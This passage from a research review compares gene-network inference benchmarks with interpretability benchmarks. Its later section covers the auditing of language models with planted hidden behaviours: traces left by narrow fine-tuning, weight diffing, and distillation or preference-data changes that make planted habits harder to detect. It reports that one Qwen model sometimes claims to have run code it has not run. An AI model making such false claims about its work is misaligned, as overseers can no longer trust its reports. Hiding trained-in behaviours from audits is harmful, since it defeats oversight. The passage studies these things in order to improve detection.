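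To simulate a knockout, the program sets a gene's maximum transcription rate to zero and lets the network settle. To simulate a knockdown, a milder disturbance, it halves the rate. For time series, the program disturbs many genes at once and records the network's recovery at 21 time points.

In DREAM3, teams received data from a knockout and a knockdown of every gene, plus between 4 and 46 time series, depending on the size of the network. The organisers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and withheld the protein levels, which biologists usually can't measure on this scale. Even so, the teams had more and better data than most real experiments provide.

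### The results of DREAM3

Twenty-nine teams entered. Each of the three sizes had five networks, two from *E. coli* and three from yeast, and the teams submitted 390 ranked lists of possible connections in all.

The organisers calculated each list's AUROC and AUPR and compared them with the scores of 100,000 randomly ordered lists. This gave two p-values, the probabilities that a random list would do at least as well. After averaging over the five networks (using the geometric mean), they combined the two into one score:

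score = −½ log₁₀(p_AUROC × p_AUPR)

A score of 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.01, and each additional point divides the p-value by ten.

Eleven of the 29 methods did no better than chance on average, with p-values above 0.01. Some teams may have been inexperienced, but well-known specialists appeared at every level of the ranking. Prill and colleagues counted failures separately for each network size, using only AUROC.

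| Genes in network | Possible connections | Teams | Teams not significantly better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 29 | 26 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 27 | 14 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 22 | 8 |

The failure rate on the smallest networks was high partly because each had only 10 to 25 real connections, which makes even a fairly good list hard to distinguish from a lucky one. On the 100-gene networks, the four best teams all scored above 30, which rules out luck, but most methods still had a precision below 0.5.

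Kevin Yip and colleagues at Yale won at all three network sizes. The general type of method made little difference. Methods based on correlation, information theory, Bayesian networks and models of the network's dynamics all appeared both in the top five and among those that did no better than guessing. Most teams ranked similarly at every size, but the team that came second on the 10-gene and 50-gene networks came fifteenth on the 100-gene ones.

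### Fan-out, fan-in and cascade errors

An overall score doesn't show what a method gets wrong, so Marbach and colleagues looked at how each method handled patterns of three genes. They gave every possible connection a confidence from 100% (top of the method's list) to 0% (bottom), and checked whether connections in a given pattern had unusually high or low confidence. Three kinds of error stood out, and the project's website, GeneNetWeaver, reports the same three across 62 methods from DREAM3 and the following year's contest, DREAM4.

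| Error | True wiring | What the method reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | A → B and A → C | An extra connection between B and C |
| Fan-in | A → C and B → C | Low confidence in one or both connections |
| Cascade | A → B → C | An extra connection A → C |

These findings concern gene networks. The parallels with circuit discovery drawn below are analogies, not test results.

Fan-out errors occur because two genes with the same regulator rise and fall together, and a method can mistake this correlation for one gene influencing the other. A method that connects components whenever their activations are correlated could make a similar mistake in a transformer when two attention heads read from the same earlier head. Methods that intervene on connections, such as ACDC, should be less vulnerable, because changing what one head passes to another has no effect if the second head doesn't use it.

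Fan-in errors occur because a gene's other regulators can hide the loss of one. Suppose either of two regulators can switch a gene on, and each alone would keep it 90% active. If they bind independently, the gene is 99% active with both, so knocking out one lowers its activity by only 9 percentage points. That drop is less than twice the standard deviation of DREAM3's noise. If the gene had only one regulator, the same knockout would reduce its activity from 90% to zero.

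The fourth-placed method on the 100-gene networks had a median confidence of 97% in a real connection when the target gene had one regulator, but 46% when it had nine, which is no better than guessing. Only the winning method still performed well on genes with many regulators.

The closest parallel in a transformer is that later components sometimes compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one alone may change little. ACDC might then discard the first connection it tests and keep the second, which becomes essential once the first is gone.

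Cascade errors come from mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one, the familiar problem with knockouts. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can change the signal one component receives from another and leave the rest alone, but they lose it if they work with whole components. For instance, if the component-selecting version of subnetwork probing correctly found every component in a chain A → B → C, InterpBench's scorers would still penalize it for a false connection from A to C wherever the architecture allowed one.

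Researchers could test these analogies on the existing models in InterpBench, which records the connections in each planted circuit. They could count how often each method adds a shortcut or misses one of several inputs, as Marbach and colleagues did for gene networks.

Schaffter and colleagues found that the kind of error a method makes depends on the evidence it uses. Methods based on statistical association between genes tended to make fan-out errors, while methods based on knockouts tended to make cascade errors. The knockout methods also scored worse on networks taken from yeast than on those from *E. coli*, because the yeast networks contain more cascades. A method's score therefore depends partly on which patterns are common in the test networks. This is also a concern for InterpBench, because many of its models share the same few circuits.

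Correcting for a known difficulty may also fail to improve accuracy. Pinna and colleagues' algorithm, which won the 100-gene contest in DREAM4, includes a step that lowers the rank of connections that may reflect only indirect effects. Schaffter and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the algorithm and a version without this step. They suggest that indirect effects are nearly always weaker than direct ones, so ranking connections by effect size already places most direct connections above indirect ones.

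Combining methods helped because they had different weaknesses. Marbach and colleagues averaged the ranks that teams gave each connection. On the 10-gene networks, the combined list from the top five teams beat the winner, and a list combining all 29 teams, including those that were guessing, would have come second. This is useful for studying an unfamiliar network, where researchers can't know in advance which method to trust. On the 100-gene networks, however, adding other teams' predictions to the winner's made the results worse.

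Averaging also can't remove a mistake that most methods share. In one 100-gene network, Prill and colleagues examined the 98 absent connections that the most teams reported as real. Fifty-one of them (52%) were shortcuts or links between genes with a common regulator, compared with under 10% of the other absent connections. Agreement between several circuit discovery methods could mislead for the same reason.

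### The winner and the noise

Yip and colleagues prepared four models for DREAM3, three of which described the network's dynamics with differential equations. They relied mainly on the fourth and simplest, which assumed Gaussian measurement noise. If deleting gene A changed gene B by more than such noise could plausibly explain, they predicted a connection from A to B.

Prill and colleagues showed that an even simpler rule would have done about as well. Let x be the level of gene B in the strain without gene A, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of B's level across all the strains. The confidence in a connection from A to B is the absolute value of

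z = (x − μ) / σ

If B averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and falls to 0.25 when A is missing, z is −5 and the connection from A to B ranks near the top. This rule would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks.

In the supplement to their paper, Marbach and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumptions. Many of the sophisticated methods assumed that regulators combine in a simple way, often by addition, which was only partly true of the simulated genes. Yip's method assumed nothing about how regulators combine. It wrongly assumed that every effect was direct, which led to many cascade errors, but its assumption about the noise was exactly right.

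For DREAM4 in 2009, the organisers made the noise more realistic. They added random fluctuations in transcription and translation, and modelled measurement error on the noise in microarrays, the chips that biologists used to measure gene activity. Schaffter and colleagues then ran Yip's method on the new 100-gene networks. It would have come seventh with a score of 57.1, compared with the winner's 71.6.

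The evidence is too weak to conclude that the method had won by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. Yip's team didn't enter this contest, and Schaffter and colleagues say the noise only partly explains the result. The networks were also new, the other teams had had a year to learn from DREAM3, and a score of 57.1 is still far better than chance. But the episode does show that a method can owe part of its lead to a detail the test's designers chose for convenience. The small gradients in InterpBench's networks may have affected the ranking of circuit discovery methods in a similar way.

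Changing the noise was a good way to test this. Benchmark designers can vary one artificial property at a time and see which results still hold, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did when they varied the overlap between features in their artificial activations.

### A network engineered into living yeast

Simulations leave out much of what happens in a cell, including some of the ways cells control genes after transcription. Cantone, Marucci and colleagues (2009) instead built a small network of known design, called IRMA, inside living yeast, and described it in *A Yeast Synthetic Network for In Vivo Assessment of Reverse-Engineering and Modeling Approaches*. IRMA is the closest biological counterpart to a planted circuit, because the experimenters chose its connections but it operates in living cells.

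A gene has a coding sequence, which specifies a protein, and a promoter, which determines when the cell reads the gene. Cantone and colleagues rewired yeast by attaching the coding sequence of one gene to the promoter of another. For example, they attached the coding sequence of the gene SWI5 to a promoter involved in digesting the sugar galactose, which the protein Gal4 normally activates, so that Gal4 would switch on SWI5.

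The finished network has five genes:

- SWI5 switches on CBF1, GAL80 and ASH1.
- CBF1 switches on GAL4, which switches on SWI5 and closes a loop.
- ASH1 represses CBF1.
- The GAL80 protein binds to the GAL4 protein and blocks it, unless galactose is present.

The experimenters could therefore turn the network on by growing the cells in galactose and off by growing them in glucose. They also deleted the cell's own copies of the network's five genes and chose promoters that depend on a single activating protein, so that other genes would have little influence on the network. These choices served much the same purpose as the strictness loss in InterpBench, which discourages components outside the planted circuit from contributing to the output.

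Cantone and colleagues measured the five genes' RNA every 20 minutes after switching the network on and every 10 minutes after switching it off. In separate experiments, they overexpressed each gene in turn, in galactose and in glucose. They then gave the data to four published algorithms. TSNI and NIR use differential equations, BANJO uses Bayesian networks, and ARACNE uses information theory. The table gives the precision of the first three. Eight of the 20 possible directed connections are real, so random guessing would average a precision of 0.40.

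| Algorithm | Switching on | Switching off | Overproduction in galactose | Overproduction in glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSNI | 0.80 | 0.60 | – | – |
| NIR | – | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| BANJO | No better than chance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

ARACNE, which doesn't infer the direction of a connection, also did no better than chance. For undirected connections, chance is 0.70.

Cantone and colleagues treat any precision above 0.40 as significant, which is too generous for such a small network. TSNI's best result was four correct connections out of five reported. Five connections picked at random from the 20 would include at least four correct ones about 6% of the time. A precision of 0.60 means three correct out of five, and a random guess would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The results are encouraging taken together, but most would be weak evidence alone.

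Most of the false connections involved GAL4 and GAL80. Their proteins act on each other directly, which RNA measurements can't be expected to show. Cantone and colleagues therefore also scored the algorithms against a simplified answer key that treats the two genes as one. TSNI's precision on the switching-on data rose to 1.00, though the chance level also rose, to 0.50. The simplification makes biological sense, but they introduced it after seeing where the algorithms had gone wrong.

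Other researchers have used still other versions of the reference network. *Functional data analysis for identifying nonlinear models of gene regulatory networks* has GAL80 repressing SWI5, because GAL80's effect shows up in SWI5's RNA. In *MIDER*, a paper on another inference method, all five methods tested linked SWI5 and GAL4. The paper counts this link as an error because SWI5 affects GAL4 only through GAL80. But Gal4 switches on SWI5 directly, so at most the link's direction is wrong.

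The network also served as a blind challenge in DREAM's second round. Mazur, Ritter and colleagues (2009) report in *Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling* that no entry accurately recovered the wiring. After the challenge, they tested their own method on the yeast data and on a simulation with the same wiring. With 40 noise-free time points from the simulation, its AUPR was 0.516, against 0.14 for guessing. With 15 time points from the yeast, it was 0.255, but only when they used the single most probable solution. Averaging over solutions gave results no better than guessing. The smaller amount of data may explain much of the difference between the yeast and simulation results. They also found that several different wirings fitted the yeast data well.

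IRMA couldn't test how well methods work when real connections are rare, because 40% of its possible connections are real, compared with 1 to 6% in DREAM3's 100-gene networks. It also couldn't test whether a method can pick out a network that interacts heavily with the rest of the cell, because IRMA's makers had isolated it. Cantone and colleagues argue that an algorithm that does better on small networks will also do better on large ones, given enough data. DREAM3's results mostly support this, but the team that fell from second to fifteenth shows that it doesn't always hold.

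Working in living cells exposed a problem that a simulation would probably have missed. When the experimenters washed the cells to change the sugar, RNA from GAL4 and GAL80 briefly rose. It also rose when they moved cells from glucose to fresh glucose, so the washing caused the rise, not the network. An algorithm could easily have inferred regulation from it. Results also varied with the experiment. *BGRMI* reports that the inference method it introduces, also called BGRMI, did best on the switching-on data, while another method, Jump3, did best on the switching-off data.

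### Why knockouts helped most

The top five teams in DREAM3 all used the time series, knockout and knockdown data, but Marbach and colleagues later concluded that the knockouts were the most informative. Yip's team owed its score mainly to the knockout data.

Schaffter and colleagues simulated 20 networks of 100 genes under three kinds of disturbance to compare how accurately the networks could be reconstructed from each. The best reconstructions came from knockouts, which disturb one gene at a time by a large amount. Knockdowns, which only halve a gene's transcription rate, gave less accurate results. The third kind slightly changed the activity of all the genes at once, and the knockout-based methods couldn't use data from it. For the methods that could, adding as many as 400 more of these experiments didn't significantly improve the results.

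There is a loose analogy with circuit discovery, where ACDC's full replacement of a signal may reveal connections that edge attribution patching underestimates.

In a knockout experiment, the experimenter also knows which gene caused the change. *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential for accurate gene regulatory network inference* (Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods that use this information, including the z-score rule and several kinds of regression, with five that use only the resulting gene activity. On simulated knockdowns, the first group scored higher at every noise level. Some of its methods reached a perfect AUPR when the noise was low, while the second group stayed below 0.6.

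To check that the labels were responsible, the researchers scrambled them, giving the methods the right measurements with the wrong targets. Accuracy fell to about chance, even with little noise. This is strong evidence that the methods depended on the labels. It suggests that the methods could also lose accuracy if a knockdown affects a gene the experimenter didn't intend.

The next test used real *E. coli* data from DREAM5, where no method had achieved an AUPR above 0.15 on the full data set. On the experiments with known targets, methods that used the target labels reached AUPRs of 0.30 to 0.38, while the other methods reached only 0.01 to 0.03.

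The gap is large, but the comparison is not entirely even. The subset covers only 41 of the 4,297 genes in the full data. Two of the five methods without labels can't infer the direction of a connection, and a third, GENIE3, tends to get the direction wrong on data from single-gene knockdowns. The researchers also counted each gene's effect on itself as a real connection when scoring the methods with labels, but not the methods without them. These self-connections are easy to find when a method knows which gene the experimenter disturbed. When the researchers removed them from the noisiest simulated data, which they consider closest to real measurements, the methods with labels lost most of their accuracy, except the z-score rule, which lost about half of its AUPR. If they scored the *E. coli* data in the same way, part of the gap there also comes from self-connections.

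Interpretability researchers always know which component they changed, so they have the kind of data that helped biologists most. A method that uses only recorded activations, such as one that links features because they tend to be active together, does not use that data.

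## Whether success on built systems carries over to natural ones

Most of the evidence on which methods infer gene networks well came from simulations, so it was unclear whether the same methods would work on living cells. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) tested this by comparing 35 methods on a simulated network and on data from real organisms. Contestants in DREAM5, the fifth round of the DREAM contest, submitted 29 of the methods, and the organisers ran the other six, which were widely used.

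### One contest, three networks

The teams received measurements of gene activity from the bacterium *E. coli*, from yeast and from a simulation, with the gene names hidden so that nobody could look up the answers. For *E. coli*, the answer key was a list of 2,066 connections with strong experimental support. For yeast, it listed connections supported by evidence both that the regulator binds near the gene and that evolution has preserved the binding site.

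The organisers made the simulation with GeneNetWeaver, using the known connections between genes in *E. coli* plus 10% random ones. Because the simulated network and the bacterium had similar connections, if methods scored differently on the two, the likely reasons are differences in how the genes behave, how the data were collected and how complete the list of true connections used for scoring is.

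The best methods differed by network. Two regression methods had the highest AUPR on the simulation. On *E. coli*, the best methods were GENIE3, which uses random forests to predict each gene's activity from that of its possible regulators, and a method that uses analysis of variance. Two methods that combine several approaches did best on yeast.

Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi (2022), in *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, later ran six methods on the same data, including their own, PORTIA. The table gives the AUPRs.

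| Method | Simulation | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENNET | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PORTIA | 0.383 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| TIGRESS | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| GENIE3 | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| PLSNET | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| ARACNe-AP | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

ENNET was clearly the best on the simulation but came fifth on *E. coli*. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only six methods, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be chance. The order on yeast means very little because all six methods were close to guessing.

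AUPR depends on how many of the possible connections are in the answer key, so the scores in different columns aren't strictly comparable. But AUROC, for which guessing always scores 0.5, also fell. GENIE3's AUROC was 0.812 on the simulation, 0.620 on *E. coli* and 0.518 on yeast.

### Why yeast was so hard

Most inference methods look for regulators whose RNA levels rise and fall with those of their targets. Marbach and colleagues found this pattern in *E. coli* but not in yeast. They think this is probably because yeast does more of its regulation after transcription, for example by switching a protein on or off once the cell has made it. The RNA data would then contain little sign of the connection.

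GeneNetWeaver could not have revealed this problem, because its equations share the methods' assumption that the amount of each protein follows the amount of its RNA. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that synthetic data tend to match the assumptions of the method under test. Similarly, the features in SynthSAEBench are linear directions by construction, so success on it wouldn't show that a language model's features are linear.

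Other differences may have contributed to the low yeast scores. The yeast answer key was less complete. Also, only 3 of the 537 yeast measurements came from experiments that deleted or overexpressed a particular regulator, compared with 67 of 806 for *E. coli*, and such experiments were very informative in simulations. DREAM5 can't separate these explanations.

### Pooled predictions and a laboratory check

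Marbach and colleagues also averaged the ranks that the teams' methods gave to each possible connection. Out of 35, the pooled list came first on the simulation, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, which gave it by far the best overall score. Pools of 20 randomly chosen methods ranked first or second compared with their members 98% of the time. Even three methods could be enough if they were of different types, and including a few poor methods did little harm.

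*EnsInfer*, a later paper on combining methods, also reports that a simple ensemble outperformed each individual method. But combining methods can't supply information that is missing from the data, so it doesn't solve the problem with yeast.

The organisers then tested 53 of the pooled predictions in the laboratory, all of them previously unknown connections involving five *E. coli* regulators. For each regulator, they added a chemical that activates it and measured the predicted targets, then repeated the experiment in a strain without the regulator. A true target should respond only when the regulator is present. Twenty-three of the 53 predictions (43%) passed, close to the 50% the organisers had expected from the answer key.

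The success rate varied greatly between regulators. Ten of the 12 predictions for purR, which controls a basic part of metabolism, held up, but none of those for rhaR did. The rhaR regulator matters only when the sugar rhamnose is present, and no experiment in the data had tested rhamnose. An average precision can therefore hide complete failure on a mechanism that no experiment activated. An interpretability method could fail in the same way if a model's harmful behaviour has a trigger that no prompt in the data contains.

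The check also shows that the *E. coli* answer key is incomplete, which probably explains some of the gap between simulated and real scores.

### Single-cell data

Newer instruments measure RNA in individual cells, which gives biologists far more data but also much more noise. BEELINE, which Pratapa and colleagues released in 2020, tests inference methods on simulated single-cell data and on seven real data sets from human and mouse cells. The real data have no definitive answer key, so BEELINE provides three substitutes, described in *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation*. One is a database of functional links between genes. The other two list where regulators bind to DNA, one in any cell type and the other in the cell type that the data come from.

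According to Chevalley and colleagues, BEELINE showed that most methods do quite poorly on single-cell data. Chen and colleagues had found a similar result in an earlier comparison. The review *Network methods for diagonal integration of unpaired single-cell multiomics data* reports that every method in that comparison did poorly on experimental data.

CausalBench uses measurements from two human cell lines instead of simulated data, with about 160,000 cells from each line. In most of these cells, experimenters had reduced the activity of one chosen gene, targeting 622 different genes in one line and 383 in the other. Chevalley and colleagues held out a fifth of the data for scoring.

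They score each network in two ways. The first compares it with databases of known interactions, on the understanding that a connection missing from the databases may still be real. The second checks the network against the held-out experiments. If a method reports a connection from A to B, then B's activity should differ between untouched cells and cells in which A is suppressed. The benchmark measures this difference with the Wasserstein distance

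W = ∫ |F₀(x) − F_A(x)| dx

where F₀(x) is the share of untouched cells in which B's activity is at most x, and F_A(x) is the same share among cells with A suppressed. If suppressing A lowers B by two units in every cell, the distance is 2. If it has no effect, the distance is close to zero.

A method's score is the average distance over the connections it reports. A method could score highly by listing only a few very strong effects, so the benchmark also estimates how often it leaves out effects that exist (the false omission rate). Neither measure distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones, so a method gets credit for cascade errors.

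In the first results, methods that used data from the interventions did no better than methods that used only data from untouched cells. This was surprising, because interventions help in theory and had helped on synthetic benchmarks. Many of the methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so the researchers had to run them on small subsets and combine the results.

Chevalley and colleagues then held a public contest for methods that make better use of interventions, reported in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (2025). The contest methods took the top places in the statistical ranking, even with only a quarter of the interventions, and the best improved markedly as they received more. The earlier disappointing results therefore seem to have been due to the methods, not the data. However, two contest methods that did well on the statistical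 measures did poorly when compared against the databases.

Mean Difference, one of the two best methods, simply ranks a connection from A to B by how much B's average activity changes when experimenters suppress A. The benchmark's main score is nearly the same quantity, so some of the method's success comes from how the score is defined. Mean Difference did almost as well against the databases, which is better evidence that it finds real interactions.

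### When a simulation predicted the right winner

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, ran largely the same methods on simulated and real data, which shows when the rankings agree. In small simulated networks of 10 genes without measurement noise, two sophisticated methods scored highest on a measure that combines precision and recall. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated examples, scored 0.92, and DCDI, which fits a causal model, scored 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80.

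The researchers then simulated the noise of single-cell instruments. DCDI and AVICI performed much worse, while Mean Difference's performance hardly changed. In noisy networks of 40 genes, with a few highly connected genes as in real cells, Mean Difference performed best, with an AUPR of 0.62.

It also did best on real data from melanoma cells, where several of the causal methods were not much better than random. The best method on the real cells was therefore the one that won in the larger, noisier simulation, not the one that won in the clean simulation. GIES, a third causal method, won on the noisy 10-gene networks but did poorly on the real cells, so adding noise to a simulation wasn't enough to identify the right method.

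This is encouraging for people who build test systems, and it fits with DREAM4, where the previous year's winning method lost its lead because of more realistic noise. But the real-data scores again favour Mean Difference, since they depend mostly on large effects. Mean Difference also came first on a more independent check, which compared the connections with known sets of related genes, but its AUPR was only 0.27, against 0.13 for guessing. The methods also disagreed with each other, and no two of their networks overlapped by more than 4.8% on the full set of 221 genes.

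### Traces of narrow training in language models

For interpretability, the equivalent question is whether a planted behaviour resembles one a language model learns in ordinary training. Experimenters usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples or documents about a single subject, whereas ordinary training covers many subjects at once.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this matters. They took 33 models with planted behaviours and ran each one, along with the model it came from, on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They then computed

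δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the activation at the j-th token in a middle layer, for the first five tokens. The web text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, so one might expect the difference to contain little information about it.

The activation differences often revealed the fine-tuned behaviour. When the researchers translated them into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The researchers also added the difference to the model's activations as it answered unrelated questions. One model, trained on false facts about baking, was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and started writing about methods of baking cakes.

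An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the planted models. An agent that could only ask questions identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agents identified finer details for 30% and 1% of the models, respectively.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by making words about baking more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with its value from the original model. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and, in two of the three models they tried, better at predicting ordinary text.

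Models given ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, showed little or no trace. This comparison is the most direct evidence that planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. It isn't conclusive, because chat training isn't a hidden behaviour, and a specific unwanted behaviour learned during chat training might leave a trace.

A second finding concerns the weights. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of differences into simple parts:

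ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u with strength σ. Keeping only the strongest part isolates much of the planted behaviour. This worked substantially better than earlier methods on the AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those that learned from example conversations. The difference fits Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that the document-trained models are easier to audit.

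A behaviour that a model learns alongside thousands of others may not be concentrated in this way. This is a reasonable guess, but a test on AuditBench can't confirm it because all the behaviours there are planted.

Both techniques also need an earlier version of the model for comparison. For the activation differences, this doesn't have to be the version from just before the model learned the behaviour, since Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well on models with false facts when it used the base model, from before chat training. They didn't test whether this would also reveal a habit that formed gradually in ordinary training. Outside auditors may have no earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues found that two tools, activation oracles and the logit lens, generally worked better when comparing two models than when given only one.

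Some signs that a fact was implanted can be detected without looking inside the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking models whether they had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to find implanted false facts, because the training documents had described those facts as surprising.

### Making planted behaviours more realistic

The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues tried this with 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. But some models, particularly a small Llama model, then learned the false facts less well.

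A weaker behaviour should be harder to find, so it's not obvious how much of the improvement came from realism. To separate the two, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same planted habit showed it about equally often. The habits were harmless, such as favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. At equal strength, mixing in an equal amount of other data no longer reliably made the habit harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

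Mixing can also introduce oddities. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a model that answers medical questions. Adding general chat data made the model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. With one chat data set, for instance, 11.1% of its answers used bulleted lists, up from 1.5%.

Subtler training has worked better. Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the original preference-training data for OLMo, an open model, and repeated that whole stage of training, so the model picked up the habit along with everything else it learned there. They also tried distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of one that already has the habit. The table shows how often activation oracles led an investigator to the right habit.

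| How the model got its habit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Changes to the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model fine-tuned on preferences | 6.0% |

Distillation takes much less compute than repeating a stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distillation hides the habit well because the new model is never trained on the stylised text that usually teaches it. All these models have only about a billion parameters, and the results varied a lot with the habit, the base model and even the source of the training data.

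A planted behaviour that is harder to find isn't necessarily more realistic, because damage from fine-tuning may also hide it. When Wang and colleagues examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. For these models, crude training had made the tool look worse than it should. In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had stayed accurate on medical questions, while models with the gender bias revealed less if they had stayed good at conversation.

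Wang and colleagues recommend moving a planted model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model's other abilities closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. The 0.8 setting makes the model more natural by the paper's measures, but the paper acknowledges that these are only proxies for realism.

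### The missing comparison

AuditBench gives some reason to think that the ranking of tools depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of planted models, but had no effect or made results slightly worse on the others. Someone choosing between tools therefore may not be able to rely on the ranking, as they could if planted behaviours inflated every tool's score by the same amount.

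Kane and colleagues' method trains a small share of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour. They tested it on planted behaviours and on two natural ones that other researchers had already found. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in some long conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't.

Each score is the strength of a behaviour after limited training, as a fraction of its strength after full training. With only 5% of its adjustable weights trained, Qwen scored 0.64 for false claims about running code. It scored 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in it. Gemma likewise needed fewer trained weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek.

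These results suggest that the method's success on planted models wasn't just an artefact of the planting. But they cover only two natural behaviours, and the researchers knew what to look for. Because only one method was tested, the results also can't show whether methods would rank the same on planted and natural models.

No published study appears to have measured how well the ranking of interpretability methods on planted behaviours predicts their ranking on natural ones. The closest evidence comes from circuit discovery, where edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did well both on InterpBench and on the ordinary models in MIB. This evidence covers only one method, and MIB's scores for ordinary models don't show whether that method found the right circuit. InterpBench's unusually small gradients may also have affected the ranking of the other methods.

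A proper study would need natural behaviours that researchers had independently confirmed, and similar models without them. It would also need planted versions of the same behaviours, made in several ways and adjusted to appear about as often as the natural ones. Every tool would need the same access in both cases, so a tool that compares a model with an earlier version could be used only if a suitable earlier version of the natural model existed.

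The hardest requirement is a fair selection of natural behaviours. Most known ones were found by prompting, so a study that used only these would favour prompting and leave out the behaviours for which white-box tools would be most valuable. Biologists had a similar problem with the incomplete *E. coli* answer key, and partly addressed it by testing new predictions in the laboratory. Auditors could likewise record what each tool predicts about a model and then search hard for the predicted behaviours.

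The study would also need many tools. With 13 tools, the number of configurations in AuditBench, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Noise in the scores would lower the correlation further, so researchers should first check how well a ranking on one set of planted models predicts the ranking on another set. If it doesn't, it probably won't predict the ranking on natural behaviours either. They could run this check now, because Szablewski and colleagues have released their directly trained and distilled models.

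## Whether the planted mechanism is the true and only answer

When a method scores badly against an answer key, the key may be wrong or incomplete. The network may not use the mechanism its makers tried to plant, or it may use another one as well. Several descriptions may also fit everything the experimenters can observe, so a method can score badly for giving a good description that differs from the key.

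How serious each of these concerns is depends on how the experimenters built the network. Tracr writes a program into the weights, so there is little doubt that the network runs it. SIIT gives less certainty, because zero ablation showed that components outside the planted circuit mattered in a few of its networks. Models with planted behaviours provide no known mechanism to score against. But even a compiled network may have several good descriptions, and biologists have found that scoring against a correct answer can be unfair.

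### Real connections that the key omits

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Gene regulatory network inference using PLS-based methods*, warn that the list of confirmed connections may be incomplete even for a thoroughly studied organism. They expect few false entries, because each one has strong experimental support. The list is therefore good evidence that a connection exists, but poor evidence that an unlisted one doesn't.

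If an organism has 200 real connections and the key contains 100 of them, a perfect method would appear to have only 50% precision. The laboratory check in DREAM5 confirmed 23 connections that would have counted as errors under the *E. coli* key.

Recall, the share of listed connections that a method finds, is a fairer measure than precision. It can still mislead if the list favours certain kinds of connection, such as those of heavily studied genes. Circuits that researchers have worked out by hand have the same weakness. For example, the published indirect object circuit is missing some attention heads.

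### Connections that the data can't settle

A simulated network has a complete answer key, but the data given to contestants may not contain enough information to recover it. Siegenthaler and Gunawan (2014), in *Assessment of Network Inference Methods*, examined this problem in DREAM4, where contestants received the results of knocking out and knocking down every gene. They call a connection non-inferable if no method can confirm it or rule it out from these results.

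Suppose gene A controls B, and B controls C. In a second network, A also controls C directly. With perfect data, the experiments would give these results:

| Gene deleted | A → B → C | The same, plus A → C |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C change | B and C change |
| B | C changes | C changes |
| C | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes |
| A, in a strain that already lacks B | C stays the same | C changes |

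Only the double knockout in the last row tells the networks apart, and it can't do so if C is already silent without B.

In *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks*, Ud-Dean and Gunawan (2014) describe the networks that fit such data by finding the largest and the smallest. The largest has an arrow from each gene to every gene downstream of it. If there are no feedback loops, the smallest leaves out every arrow that a longer path could replace. An arrow that appears only in the largest may or may not exist, so if there are d such arrows, 2ᵈ networks fit the data.

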